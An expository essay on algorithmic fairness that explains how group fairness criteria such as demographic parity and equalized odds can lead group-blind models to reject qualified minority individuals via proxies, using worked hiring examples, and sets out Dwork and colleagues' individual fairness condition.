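# How group fairness rules can harm minority individuals who resemble the majority, and the case for individual fairness criteria

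## Group criteria, individual criteria and what counts as harm

Group fairness criteria are statistical tests for discrimination in automated decisions such as hiring, lending and university admission. Each test compares one number between two groups, such as the share of women and the share of men whom a hiring model accepts, and the model passes if the two numbers are close enough. Individual fairness criteria compare pairs of people. Developers mostly use the group tests, which are easier to compute. But a group-wide number doesn't measure how the model treats each member, so a model can pass a group test while rejecting well-qualified members of the group the test is meant to protect.

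In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated hiring decisions for 2,000 applicants. Only work experience had counted in the firm's past decisions, but men had more of it on average (11 years against 5), and women tended to have longer hair. A model trained on those decisions accepted far more men than women. A second model, adjusted to even out the rates, had no access to applicants' sex when it decided, and it closed the gap by favouring long hair. A woman with twelve years of experience, whom the first model would have accepted, could now be rejected because she had short hair. The simulation produced several such women. Lipton and colleagues grant that no real employer would knowingly use hair length, and they chose it because it is plainly irrelevant to the job.

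### Scores, thresholds and the group criteria

Most models of this kind first produce a score, typically an estimated probability of the outcome the decision maker wants, such as the applicant doing the job well or repaying the loan. They then accept applicants who score above a threshold and reject those who score below it. If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad, a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors, as the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fair machine learning explains. If wrong acceptances are worse, the threshold should be higher. In the hiring simulation, the chance that the firm would have hired someone passes one half at 10.2 years of experience and is about 99% at twelve years, so the woman with short hair was not a borderline case.

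A false positive is an unqualified person the model accepts, and a false negative is a qualified person it rejects. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the model accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts. The following counts are imaginary.

| | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, accepted | Unqualified, rejected | Total |
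| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 32 | 8 | 6 | 54 | 100 |
| Men | 48 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 100 |

The model accepts 38 women and 52 men. The disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate of favourable decisions before anyone applies a fairness rule. Here that group is women, and men are the advantaged group.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires both groups to have the same acceptance rate. The model fails this criterion because its acceptance rates are 38% and 52%. The p-% rule is less strict, requiring the ratio of one group's acceptance rate to the other's to be at least p%. Here the ratio is 38/52, or 73%, which satisfies a 70% rule but not an 80% rule. Zafar and colleagues, in *Fairness Constraints* (2015), took the idea from the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission is now close to withdrawing its guidelines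 on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Lipton and colleagues always divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, so their ratio can exceed 100%. The adjusted model in the hair-length simulation reached 105%, which means it accepted women at a slightly higher rate than men, but it still turned away some of the most experienced women.

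Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, under which the true positive rate and the false positive rate must each be the same in both groups. The model in the table passes. It accepts 32 of 40 qualified women and 48 of 60 qualified men, which is 80% in both cases, and it accepts 10% of the unqualified in both groups. (Equal opportunity, a weaker version from the same paper, drops the condition on false positives.)

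So a set of decisions can satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity, or the reverse. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (De Raaij, 2026), illustrates the second case with two groups of four people, two of them qualified in each group. A classifier gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other. It accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, but it fails equalized odds because its error rates differ between the groups.

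Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity is that it can rule out a model that makes no mistakes. In the table, flawless decisions would accept 40 women and 60 men, a ratio of 67%. Equalized odds always permits flawless decisions, but it has an awkward consequence when decisions rest on probabilities. De Raaij supposes that a bank knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to anyone whose chance is at least 75%. In one group the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in the other from 0.5 to 1. The bank then refuses about 56% of the people in the first group who would have repaid, and about 42% in the second. It therefore fails equalized odds, even though it uses accurate scores and the same threshold for everybody.

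All of these criteria depend only on the cells of the table. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they ignore the features behind a decision. If a model rejects a qualified woman it used to accept and accepts another qualified woman in her place, no cell changes. Demographic parity also does not distinguish between raising the women's acceptances from 38 to 52 by accepting 14 more women and doing so by accepting 24 more and dropping 10 who were accepted before.

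*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness, the requirement that people who are alike for the purpose of a decision be treated alike. It needs a similarity measure, a rule for judging how alike two people are for that decision.

### Why deleting the group column is not enough

A decision rule is group-aware if it takes group membership as an input and group-blind if it does not. An employer who sets a separate cut-off score for each group (a group-specific threshold) uses a group-aware rule. The adjusted hiring model was group-blind. It came from a disparate learning process, which uses group membership during training but produces a model that does not take it as an input.

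Blindness in this sense only restricts the model's list of inputs. The model can still have information about group membership, because other features are usually proxies for it, whether or not they bear on the decision. A single proxy may be very weak. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. But many weak proxies together can predict membership well. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart on some bell-shaped feature. The best guess at membership from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time. With a hundred independent features of the same strength, which a browsing history can easily contain, it is right about 84% of the time.

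Deleting the proxies as well is rarely practical. ZIP codes are a proxy for race in much of the United States, but Goethals, Favier and Calders point out in *Reranking individuals* (2024) that almost any feature correlates with group membership to some degree, and that some strongly correlated features, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision. Fazelpour and Lipton give a more realistic example than hair length in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). An applicant's subfield of computer science is evidence of both skills and sex, since more women have gone into human-computer interaction than into machine learning. A model that uses subfield to reach parity helps women in human-computer interaction and penalises women in machine learning, where they are scarcest.

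If the remaining features determine group membership exactly, a group-blind rule can reproduce any group-aware rule by first inferring each person's group. Lipton and colleagues regard that as an edge case. Using records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university, they tried to predict gender from the other features, including country and field of interest. Given a random man and a random woman, their model would tell which was which 59% of the time. A rule can use such predictions to shift the rates of whole groups, even though they are far too inaccurate to identify each person's gender reliably.

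### Worse off than what?

Whether the rejected applicant has lost anything depends on what decision she would otherwise have received. Lipton and colleagues compare decisions with those of the unconstrained model, which is trained for accuracy alone. On this baseline, a fairness rule harms a person if the unconstrained model would have given that person a better decision, and "harm" has this meaning below unless qualified. Their "do no harm" condition requires every member of the disadvantaged group whom the unconstrained model accepts to stay accepted.

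*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) applies the same baseline to groups, requiring that no group's average error rise above its level under the unconstrained model. This protects an individual much less, because the group's error does not change if ten qualified women lose their places to ten equally qualified women.

The unconstrained baseline is appealing mostly because it is easy to use. Anyone who has both models can run them on the same applicant and see whether the decision changes. But the unconstrained model makes mistakes, and it learned from past decisions that may have been unfair. Each of these problems suggests a different baseline.

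One baseline is a perfectly accurate decision, which accepts all the qualified applicants and nobody else. In the table, six of the 38 women whom the model accepts are unqualified. If a fairness rule rejects one of those six, she is worse off than under the unconstrained model, but no worse off than under a perfectly accurate decision. The unconstrained model also rejects eight qualified women. A fairness rule that still rejects them does them no harm relative to that model, but it does harm them relative to an accurate decision, which would have given each of them a job. Nobody can apply this baseline when the decision is made, so Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, start from a perfect predictor and then substitute a probability. Even afterwards, an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done.

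The other baseline is a model trained on unbiased data. Goethals and colleagues give a schematic example in which women earn 10% less than men with the same education, purely because of prejudice, and a model predicts who has a high income. A man with x years of education scores x/50, a woman with the same education scores 90% of that, and the threshold is 0.5. If we treat a high-income prediction as an acceptance, the model accepts a man with 26 years of education, who scores 0.52, and rejects a woman with the same education, who scores 0.468. A fairness rule that changes the decisions for some other people but not for her does not harm her compared with the unconstrained model, which had already rejected her. A model trained on unbiased data would have scored her at 0.52 and accepted her, so her rejection is a harm on that baseline.

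If places are limited, correcting the women's scores can also make a man worse off. More women pass the threshold, so it has to rise, say to 0.53, and the man with a score of 0.52 is rejected. He is worse off than under the unconstrained model, but a model with unbiased data and the same number of places would also have rejected him.

Unbiased data are usually unavailable. Lipton and colleagues got round this by adding bias to the admissions records themselves. Men and women had been admitted at rates within one percentage point of each other, and the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections before training. The original labels record the decisions without that added bias, though they may contain other biases.

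### Two complaints

Someone harmed by a fairness rule may want to point to a person who did better, and the other person's group matters a good deal.

One complaint against a group fairness rule is that it can pass someone over for a lower-ranked member of the same group. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, describe two women, A and B, who apply to a college. The unconstrained model puts B's probability of admission above one half and A's below. After an adjustment for parity between the sexes, these positions reverse, and the college accepts A and rejects B. The adjustment has changed the within-group order, which is the ranking of a group's members by the unconstrained model's score. Baumann and colleagues state the corresponding requirement for a single decision rule, which is that within each group, everyone it accepts must have a higher probability of being qualified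 than everyone it rejects.

This complaint covers only some harms. For each group, Kim and colleagues measure the share of members who move from rejection to acceptance and the share who move the other way. Under their basic definition, the treatment of a group is unfair only if both shares are appreciable, so an employer who raises the threshold for all men does not count as unfair. Men between the old and new thresholds are harmed, but none of them has lost out to a lower-ranked man.

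Suppose an employer sets a hiring threshold of 0.45 for women and 0.55 for men, and a man and a woman both score 0.50. She gets the job and he does not. He can complain that the employer treated him differently from a similar person in the other group. Nobody can complain of being passed over within their own group, because the ranking within each group is unchanged. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate the conflict between group and individual fairness criteria, since group-specific thresholds even out acceptance rates but treat similar people from different groups inconsistently.

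A group-blind rule cannot treat a man and a woman differently if they match on every feature it uses, but it can if they match on what matters for the job and differ on a proxy for gender. The applicant with short hair can make both complaints. The adjusted model ranked her behind women with longer hair and much less experience, and it accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired.

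Each complaint rests on an assumption about the data. Kim and colleagues assume that past decisions contain no bias among members of the same group, which they call "not too absurd" and leave for further debate. If they are wrong, the old order may not deserve protection. The comparison across groups assumes that equal scores mean equal merit, but in Goethals and colleagues' example they do not. A woman who scores 0.45 has the same 25 years of education as a man who scores 0.50, so the lower threshold for women treats like people alike. Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that clashes between individual and group measures usually come from such unstated disagreements about facts and morality, and that once people have settled these, they seldom need to set one type of measure against the other.

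## How a rule that balances groups can reject a qualified member of the disadvantaged group

The hiring model that favoured long hair came from a disparate learning process. Developers use such methods mostly where they believe the law forbids using group membership as an input. The earliest version Lipton and colleagues identify used group membership to choose which rules to remove from an expert system, a program that decides by explicit rules. Later versions edit the training data or, like the one that produced the hair-length result, change what the model is trained to do.

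### How weight moves onto a proxy

A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, so an applicant might score one point for each year of experience. Training normally picks the weights that best fit past decisions. The method in *Fairness Constraints* adds a condition, which is that the score must have almost no covariance with group membership across the training examples. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When there are two groups, here men and women, it equals

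p(1 − p) × (men's average score − women's average score),

where p is the share of men. The condition therefore requires the two average scores to be nearly equal. The developer sets the largest covariance allowed, and a smaller limit is stricter.

In the hair-length simulation, men have six more years of experience on average, and women have about ten more centimetres of hair. If each year counts for one point, men score six points more on average. Training can close this gap by giving experience no weight, but the model then loses the only feature that explains the firm's past decisions. Training can instead give each centimetre of hair about 0.6 points, which raises women's average score by about six points relative to men's. Hair length does not help predict past decisions once experience is known, so it was useless to the unconstrained model and becomes useful only for meeting the condition.

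If no feature carried any information about sex, the model could equalise the two groups only by accepting everyone or nobody.

Training uses applicants' sex only to enforce the fairness condition. The trained model then scores a new applicant on experience and hair, without sex as an input. *Fairness Constraints* notes that a developer can also write the condition as a penalty added to the training loss. Either way, training makes hair a stand-in for sex without anyone having to choose it.

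### Eight applicants, four jobs

The following applicants are imaginary. The last column is the score when each centimetre of hair counts for 0.3 points.

| Applicant | Sex | Experience (years) | Hair (cm) | Experience + 0.3 × hair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Woman | 14 | 2 | 14.6 |
| B | Woman | 5 | 42 | 17.6 |
| C | Woman | 4 | 42 | 16.6 |
| D | Woman | 3 | 37 | 14.1 |
| E | Man | 15 | 12 | 18.6 |
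| F | Man | 13 | 12 | 16.6 |
| G | Man | 12 | 12 | 15.6 |
| H | Man | 3 | 12 | 6.6 |

A firm that hires the top four candidates on experience alone takes A, E, F and G, one woman and three men. If it uses the combined score instead, it takes E, B, C and F. That is half the women and half the men, so demographic parity holds exactly. But the firm now rejects A, who has 14 years of experience, and hires B and C, who have five and four years. A would have needed more than 16 years to stay in the top four.

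No other weight on hair would have let the firm hire A and still hire two women and two men. The men all have hair of the same length, so their order never changes, and if the firm hires exactly two of them, they are E and F. Two women must therefore outscore G. If the weight is w, A scores 14 + 2w and G scores 12 + 12w, so A is ahead only while w is below 0.2. B scores 5 + 42w and overtakes G only when w is above 0.23. C needs a weight above 0.27, and D one above 0.36. A is therefore already behind G at every weight that puts another woman ahead of him. The firm hires two women and two men only at weights between about 0.27 and 0.4, and the two women are always B and C. Above 0.4, D overtakes F as well, and the firm hires three women and one man.

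A loses her place before the firm reaches parity. At a weight of 0.25, the firm hires E, F, B and G, so B has replaced A and the number of women hired is still one.

The covariance condition can lead to this outcome. The men average 4.25 more years of experience and the women 18.75 more centimetres of hair, so the two groups' average scores are equal at a weight of 4.25/18.75, or about 0.227. At that weight B scores slightly higher than A, 14.52 to 14.45, and both score below G. The model meets the condition exactly and the firm still hires three men and one woman, but the woman it hires is no longer A. *Fairness Constraints* uses average scores because acceptance rates are hard to optimise directly. In its experiments, lower covariance went with more equal acceptance rates, but the paper reports this link only as an observation.

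### Full and partial information about the group

If A's hair had been 42 cm long, every woman's hair would have been far longer than every man's, so hair length would have identified sex as well as a column for sex. A weight of 0.25 would then have given the jobs to A, B, E and F, the two most experienced women and the two most experienced men. A firm that used sex openly and ranked each group by experience would choose the same four people. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds of this kind are the most accurate way to reach parity.

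This is full encoding, and it lets a group-blind rule copy any group-aware one. Lipton and colleagues argue that the copy should be no less legally suspect than the original. A reviewer of their paper replied that a developer would probably check for full encoding before training a model. Even with that check, developers have a reason to collect features that have nothing to do with the job, because disparate learning processes perform better when the data contain more clues to group membership.

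With A's hair at 2 cm, the model misjudges her. Hair still reveals everyone's sex in this small example, because only the men have hair of exactly 12 cm. A flexible enough model could use that fact to keep her, but a weighted sum can't, because it always treats shorter hair as more male. Lipton and colleagues group this case, where the model can't recover sex from the features, with the case where the features don't contain that information. In a large pool of applicants, the information is usually missing, because some men and some women have the same features and no group-blind model can tell them apart.

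Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, worked out what the most accurate group-blind rule does in that situation. For demographic parity between equally large groups of men and women, it accepts an applicant whose chance of being qualified is above

1/2 + k(2m − 1),

where m is the probability that a person with those features is a man, and k is just large enough to bring the gap between the groups within the permitted limit. The unconstrained model's bar is one half for everybody. If k is 0.1, an applicant whose features are 90% likely to belong to a man faces a bar of 0.58, and one whose features are 10% likely to faces a bar of 0.42. A woman with a 55% chance of being qualified and typically male features was above the old bar and is below the new one. A man with a 45% chance and typically female features now gets in.

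Weak proxies make these swings larger. Suppose the features sort applicants into two equally large types, one 55% men and the other 45% men, and a rule sets the bar at 0.6 for the first type and 0.4 for the second. Men then face an average bar of 0.51 and women an average of 0.49. The 0.2 difference between types produces a difference of only 0.02 between the sexes, and 45% of women face the higher bar. Hou and Zhang prove a general result of this sort for equal opportunity. If a rule can use group membership, k stays below a fixed bound however small the permitted gap, but if it cannot, halving the permitted gap roughly doubles k in some populations.

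The same arithmetic explains why a developer can't close the gap between groups just by estimating each person's group and applying the correction designed for it. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on simulated data, and the gap remained. The corrections would be large enough if every guess were right, but they largely cancel out when many guesses are wrong. A group-blind rule that does reach parity therefore has to make the corrections larger.

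Generali Lince and colleagues study numerical predictions, such as salaries, and derive the most accurate group-blind way to bring two groups' predictions closer together. One version of the method pairs people who look like members of one group with people who look like members of the other, and moves the two predictions in each pair towards each other. The prediction moves further for the person whose features more strongly indicate one group, and it stays the same for someone whose features indicate neither. The size and direction of the change to a woman's prediction therefore depend on which group she resembles and how strongly.

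Lipton and colleagues showed only through examples that group-blind methods disturb the ranking within groups. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that this is unavoidable when the unconstrained scores are distributed differently in the two groups and no one's features determine their group. Under these conditions, any group-blind score with the same distribution in both groups must reverse or tie the ranking of some people in the same group whom the unconstrained score ranked differently.

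The proof is by contradiction. If the new score kept both groups in their old order, each value of the new score would correspond to one value of the old score. Both scores depend only on features, and any set of features could belong to a man or a woman, so the correspondence would have to be the same for both sexes. Since the new scores have the same distribution in both groups, the old scores would have had the same distribution too, and there would have been no gap to correct.

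The theorem applies to every group-blind score, so a more sophisticated algorithm doesn't avoid it. But it covers the whole range of scores, and an employer usually cares about one cut-off. Two people can swap places in the ranking and both still be hired or both rejected. Divol and Gaucher conclude only that highly qualified members of a protected group could suffer, and their result doesn't show how many would.

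### Simulated hiring and altered admissions records

Lipton and colleagues trained their hiring models on 70% of the 2,000 simulated applicants and tested them on the rest. The unconstrained model matched 96% of the firm's decisions and accepted women at 26% of the rate for men. The covariance condition closed that gap but reduced the share of matching decisions to 74%.

Part of that harm comes from the simulation's design. An applicant's chance of being hired climbs from about 1% at 8.4 years of experience to about 99% at 12 years, and the simulation's formulas put roughly four in five applicants outside that range, so there are few borderline cases to adjust. A rule that evens out the acceptance rates has to overturn decisions that were nearly certain, and this model used hair length to help pick which ones. As a result, it rejected some women with 12 or more years of experience. With more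 borderline applicants, a rule could close the same gap by changing less clear-cut decisions.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns that deploying a rule of this kind, called a disparate learning process, may also create incentives that amplify the injustice it was meant to correct. In the paper's example of computer science subfields, the rule disadvantages women in machine learning because few women work there, which gives other women a reason to avoid the subfield.

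Lipton and colleagues' study of master's applicants is more realistic because it used real people. The only artificial part was the gap between men and women, which the researchers created by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Nothing in the records indicated gender as clearly as hair length, and guesses at gender from the other features were only slightly better than chance.

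The constrained model rejected 43 people whom the unconstrained model had accepted. Five were women. The other 38 were men, as one would expect from a rule meant to raise women's relative admission rate.

So the harm can occur with ordinary application data and weak proxies, but the study is poor evidence of how often it occurs. Five people is a small count, and relabelling a different random quarter of the admitted women might have changed it. The researchers also chose how much bias to inject, which determined how large a correction the model had to make. "Acceptance" here means acceptance by a model trained on the altered labels, not by the university.

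One reviewer of the paper thought that most of its theory followed almost directly from earlier work, and found the experiments fairly unsurprising. Another pointed out that the theorems assume the best possible classifier is already known, while real models have to learn from data, and asked when to expect the results in practice.

### When the harm arises

The harm can occur only if the unconstrained model leaves a gap between the groups, because a model that already satisfies the criterion needs no adjustment. The features must also carry some information about group membership, but not enough for the model to recover it fully. Even then, a woman loses her place only if she resembles the men and is close enough to the bar for the adjustment to push her below it. With 17 years of experience, A would still have been hired at a weight of 0.3.

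The number of places also matters. If the firm in the example could hire six people using the combined score, it would add G and A to the four it already hires. It would then hire three women and three men, including everyone hired on experience alone.

*Fairness Constraints* offers a version of its method that works much this way. The developer names people in the training data whom the unconstrained model accepts, and requires the new model not to reject them. On real data, the paper used this option to protect people outside the disadvantaged group: men in a set of census records, and customers younger than 25 or older than 60 in a bank's marketing data. The resulting models evened out the acceptance rates by accepting more people from both groups, and they were less accurate at any given p-% ratio than models without the protection. A developer could use the same option for women like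 A, but it does not guarantee protection for a future applicant whose features differ from those of everyone on the list.

Equalized odds can cause the same harm as demographic parity. Suppose that six of the eight applicants, all except D and H, would do the job well. On experience alone, the firm hires one of the three qualified women and all three qualified men. With a weight of 0.3 on hair, it hires two of the three qualified applicants in each group and nobody unqualified. This satisfies equalized odds, but the firm still rejects A. It hires four qualified people in both cases, so the total number of errors is the same.

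If only A, E, F and G are qualified, hiring on experience alone makes no mistakes. It already satisfies equalized odds, so this criterion requires no change and A keeps her job. She would lose the job under demographic parity in both versions of the example. Equalized odds and equal opportunity put someone like A at risk when the unconstrained model makes more mistakes about one group than about the other.

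Hou and Zhang's moving bar has the same general form under equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and equal overall accuracy. Under equal opportunity, the adjustment to the bar depends on how likely a qualified person with given features is to be a man, and it is larger for people who are more likely to be qualified. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), a companion to *Fairness Constraints*, gives developers a training method for these criteria. It applies the covariance condition to the people a model misclassifies, so that the model's errors no longer fall more heavily on one group.

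Fairness rules can also produce odd reversals for reasons unrelated to proxies. Nachum and Jiang (2019) argue in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* that as a developer gradually reduces the permitted gap between two groups, each person's prediction should move in only one direction, a property they call slack-consistency. Otherwise a person might gain a place under a mild version of a rule and lose it under a stricter one.

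They trained linear models on three public datasets, covering personal income, reoffending, and community crime rates, and applied demographic parity and equal opportunity at many limits. In most cases, a group's average prediction moved first one way and then the other as the limit changed. In the income data, women's average score could fall while the share of women the model accepted rose. These were simple models with a single fairness condition, so model complexity can't explain the results.

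Group-specific thresholds had the same problem in most of their tests, even though they use group membership openly. In one constructed example, the most accurate threshold for the disadvantaged group without any fairness rule is 0.75, so a member who scores 0.24 is rejected. If acceptance rates may differ by up to ten percentage points, the most accurate threshold for that group drops to 0.15, and the same person is accepted. If the rates must be exactly equal, it rises to 0.25, and the person is rejected again. This happens because the score is inaccurate, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better applicant. Nachum and Jiang prove that the reversals disappear if the scores are exact probabilities that take membership into account and the rule may decide some cases at the threshold by lottery. They concede that both conditions are hard to meet, since membership is often unavailable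 when the decision is made and few people would want their loan decided at random.

The person who scores 0.24 is worse off under exact parity than under the looser rule, but no worse off than under the unconstrained model, which would also have rejected them. No one in the same group with a lower score has taken their place either, because a group-specific threshold does not change the ranking within the group. A's case differs in both respects. Nachum and Jiang's results on real data concern group averages and thresholds, so they show that the reversals are common, but not how many people are worse off under a fairness rule than they would be under the unconstrained model.

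## The case for treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues argue that demographic parity is too weak a definition of fairness, because a decision maker can accept two groups at the same rate and still treat people in one of them badly. They would compare individuals instead. Applicant A seems an obvious candidate for this kind of protection, because the hiring rule rejected her with 14 years of experience but hired women with five and four years.

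### Equal rates, wrong people

In their first example, a minority steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented students into finance, while everyone else does the opposite. A firm that wants talented people but knows only the majority's habits recruits people with a background in economics. It can take the same share of each group and still miss the minority's best candidates. The firm makes this mistake because it ignores group membership and so treats a degree as the same sign of talent in everyone.

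In the second example, the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately accepts unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify rejecting the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this senseless, but parity allows it. They also describe a milder version, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Their source is a private communication, so the anecdote does not show that the practice is common. A firm can also create a bad record for the group by accident if it picks members at random. The hair-length rule could have the same effect if B and C, whom the firm hired instead of A, do badly, because the firm's records would then make women look like weaker employees than they are.

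The third example is subset targeting. Parity for a group does not imply parity for the smaller groups inside it. An advertiser can show an advert to equal shares of women and men but choose women who are likely to want the product and men who are very unlikely to. Dwork and colleagues give a more serious example. Suppose one in ten HIV-positive people has AIDS, and an advertising network puts everyone with AIDS in the same category as a tenth of HIV-negative people. Parity holds because the category contains a tenth of each group, but a company that refuses to deal with anyone in the category excludes everyone with AIDS.

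All three examples target demographic parity, and Dwork and colleagues wrote them before Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds. A firm that accepted unqualified women and qualified men would violate equalized odds. But a construction in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) satisfies both criteria. Half of each group has one set of features, and the other half has a second, almost identical set. The classifier accepts everyone with the first set and nobody with the second. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal, and so are their error rates if qualified people are distributed the same way in both groups. The classifier still rejects half the population while accepting people who hardly differ from them.

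### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues state their alternative as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the similarity measure. It is 0 if x and y are the same for the purpose of the decision, and close to 1 if they are very different. M is the decision rule, and M(x) is the set of probabilities it assigns to person x's possible outcomes. D measures how far apart two such sets are. One common choice for D is total variation distance. When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, this is the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. If x and y are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points. This kind of bound is a Lipschitz condition.

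A second choice for D limits the ratio between two people's chances, which matters when the chances are small. Under total variation distance, one person may have a 5% chance and someone 0.05 away may have none. Under the ratio version, the second person must have a chance of at least about 4.8%.

The condition applies to probabilities because a rule that gives only yes-or-no decisions can rarely satisfy it. The distance between a yes and a no is 1, so any two people less than 1 apart would have to receive the same decision. Suppose each year's difference in experience between the eight applicants in the hiring example counts for 1/12, so that E, with 15 years, and H, with three, are exactly 1 apart. E and A must then get the same decision, as must A and F, F and G, G and B, and so on down to H, so the firm could only hire everybody or nobody. If it uses a lottery, an applicant's chance can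 fall gradually as experience falls.

Many rules satisfy the condition for a given measure, including the useless rule that gives everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues let the decision maker choose among them. The decision maker assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, measuring how undesirable it is, then looks for the rule with the lowest expected loss that satisfies the condition. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The expected loss is a weighted sum of people's probabilities, which are the unknowns, and the condition limits how much those probabilities can differ between each pair of people. Two thousand applicants give about two million pairs. The solution covers only the people in the data, so the decision maker still has to extend it to new applicants.

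A case with two applicants shows what the program does. J has a 90% chance of being qualified and K a 40% chance, and a wrong decision about either costs the firm 1. A regulator's similarity measure, based on less information than the firm has, puts them 0.2 apart. If the firm accepts J with probability j and K with probability k, its expected number of errors is

(0.9 − 0.8j) + (0.4 + 0.2k).

Without the condition, the firm accepts J and rejects K, and expects 0.5 errors. With the condition, the probabilities of accepting J and K, j and k, may differ by no more than 0.2. The firm can lower j by 0.8, which adds 0.64 expected errors, or raise k by 0.8, which adds 0.16. It therefore accepts J with probability 1 and K with probability 0.8, and expects 0.66 errors.

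Now suppose J has a 60% chance of being qualified and K a 10% chance. Raising K's chance of acceptance by 80 points would add 0.64 errors, while lowering J's by the same amount would add only 0.16. The firm therefore rejects K and accepts J with a probability of only 0.2, although the unconstrained rule would have accepted J for certain. An individual fairness rule can harm people too, because it limits the gap between two people's chances but does not determine whether the firm narrows it by helping one or hurting the other.

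Dwork and colleagues designed this scheme for decision makers they do not trust. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Their main example is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. The bank Capital One used these segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. If the network's sorting satisfies the condition, so does anything the bank does using only the segments, and the bank can pursue whatever customers it likes without anyone having to inspect its methods.

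### When the condition also produces parity

The Lipschitz condition applies to pairs of individuals, but it also limits the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. The limit depends on the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least work needed to reshape one group into the other if each were a pile of earth spread over the possible features. For groups of equal size, it is the average distance between partners when their members are paired as closely as possible.

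The closest pairing of the eight applicants by experience alone matches A with E, B with F, C with G and D with H. The pairs differ by 1, 8, 8 and 0 years, an average of 4.25. With each year of difference counted as a distance of 1/12, the earthmover distance is 0.35.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in acceptance rates under any rule satisfying the condition equals the earthmover distance. (The result uses total variation distance and assumes that no two people are more than 1 apart.) The gap can't be larger because, in each pair, the man's chance can exceed the woman's by at most the distance between them, so the men's average chance can exceed the women's by at most the average distance. Dwork and colleagues use linear programming theory to show that some rule reaches this limit.

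In the example, that rule is to draw a cut-off at random, with every value between three and 15 years of experience equally likely, and hire everyone above it. An applicant's chance of being hired is then (experience − 3)/12. The average chance is 29% for women and 65% for men, a gap of 35 points before rounding.

So the condition guarantees approximate parity only if the groups are close on the chosen measure. When they are far apart, a rule may still reach parity, for example by accepting everyone, but the condition does not require it.

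### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues consider groups that are far apart. Suppose a minority makes up 100 people in a population of 1,000. Ninety of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900 people. A lender shows good loan terms to people with high scores and worse terms to those with low scores. The two score bands are very different under the measure, so the condition permits this.

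If we also require parity, the minority must see the good terms about as often as everyone else. Nearly all of them have low scores, so the lender has to treat people with low scores much like people with high scores, and it ends up treating everyone almost identically. Without the parity requirement, a lender hostile to the minority can show people with low scores an insulting message instead of the worse terms. The message drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else, without violating the condition that similar people be treated similarly.

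Their solution, fair affirmative action, requires parity between groups. It keeps the condition that similar people be treated similarly within each group but relaxes it between groups. The first step assigns each minority member a set of counterparts in the majority, with a probability for each. This assignment spreads the minority evenly over the majority, gives similar minority members similar counterparts, and keeps the total distance between members and their counterparts as small as possible. The second step solves the linear program for the majority alone, with a loss that also accounts for the minority members assigned to each person. Each minority member then gets the average treatment of their counterparts.

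This would work well for A. Suppose the men keep the chances they had under the random cut-off, which are 100% for E, 83% for F, 75% for G and 0% for H. A has nine more years of experience than the next woman, so the method can assign her mainly to E, and her chance would be above 95%. The women's average chance would rise to 65%, the same as the men's. But the method achieves this by treating similar men and women differently. D and H both have three years of experience, but D's chance would be more than 40% and H's would be zero.

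Dwork and colleagues compare this with a simpler scheme that imposes parity but doesn't require similar treatment for similar people in different groups. That scheme would allow the self-fulfilling prophecy, because the firm could accept any minority applicants it liked as long as it treated similar minority applicants alike. Their method discourages this by keeping the total distance between counterparts small. Like the group-aware rules with separate thresholds, it needs to know each applicant's group.

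### Three tests of the rule that harmed A

The most common test for individual discrimination is a flip test, which changes a person's recorded group, keeps all other features the same, and checks whether the decision changes. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) defines it as requiring the same prediction whichever race is recorded, provided the other features are the same. Developers still rely on this idea. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes software that automatically searches for as many pairs of inputs as possible that differ only in a sensitive feature but receive different decisions.

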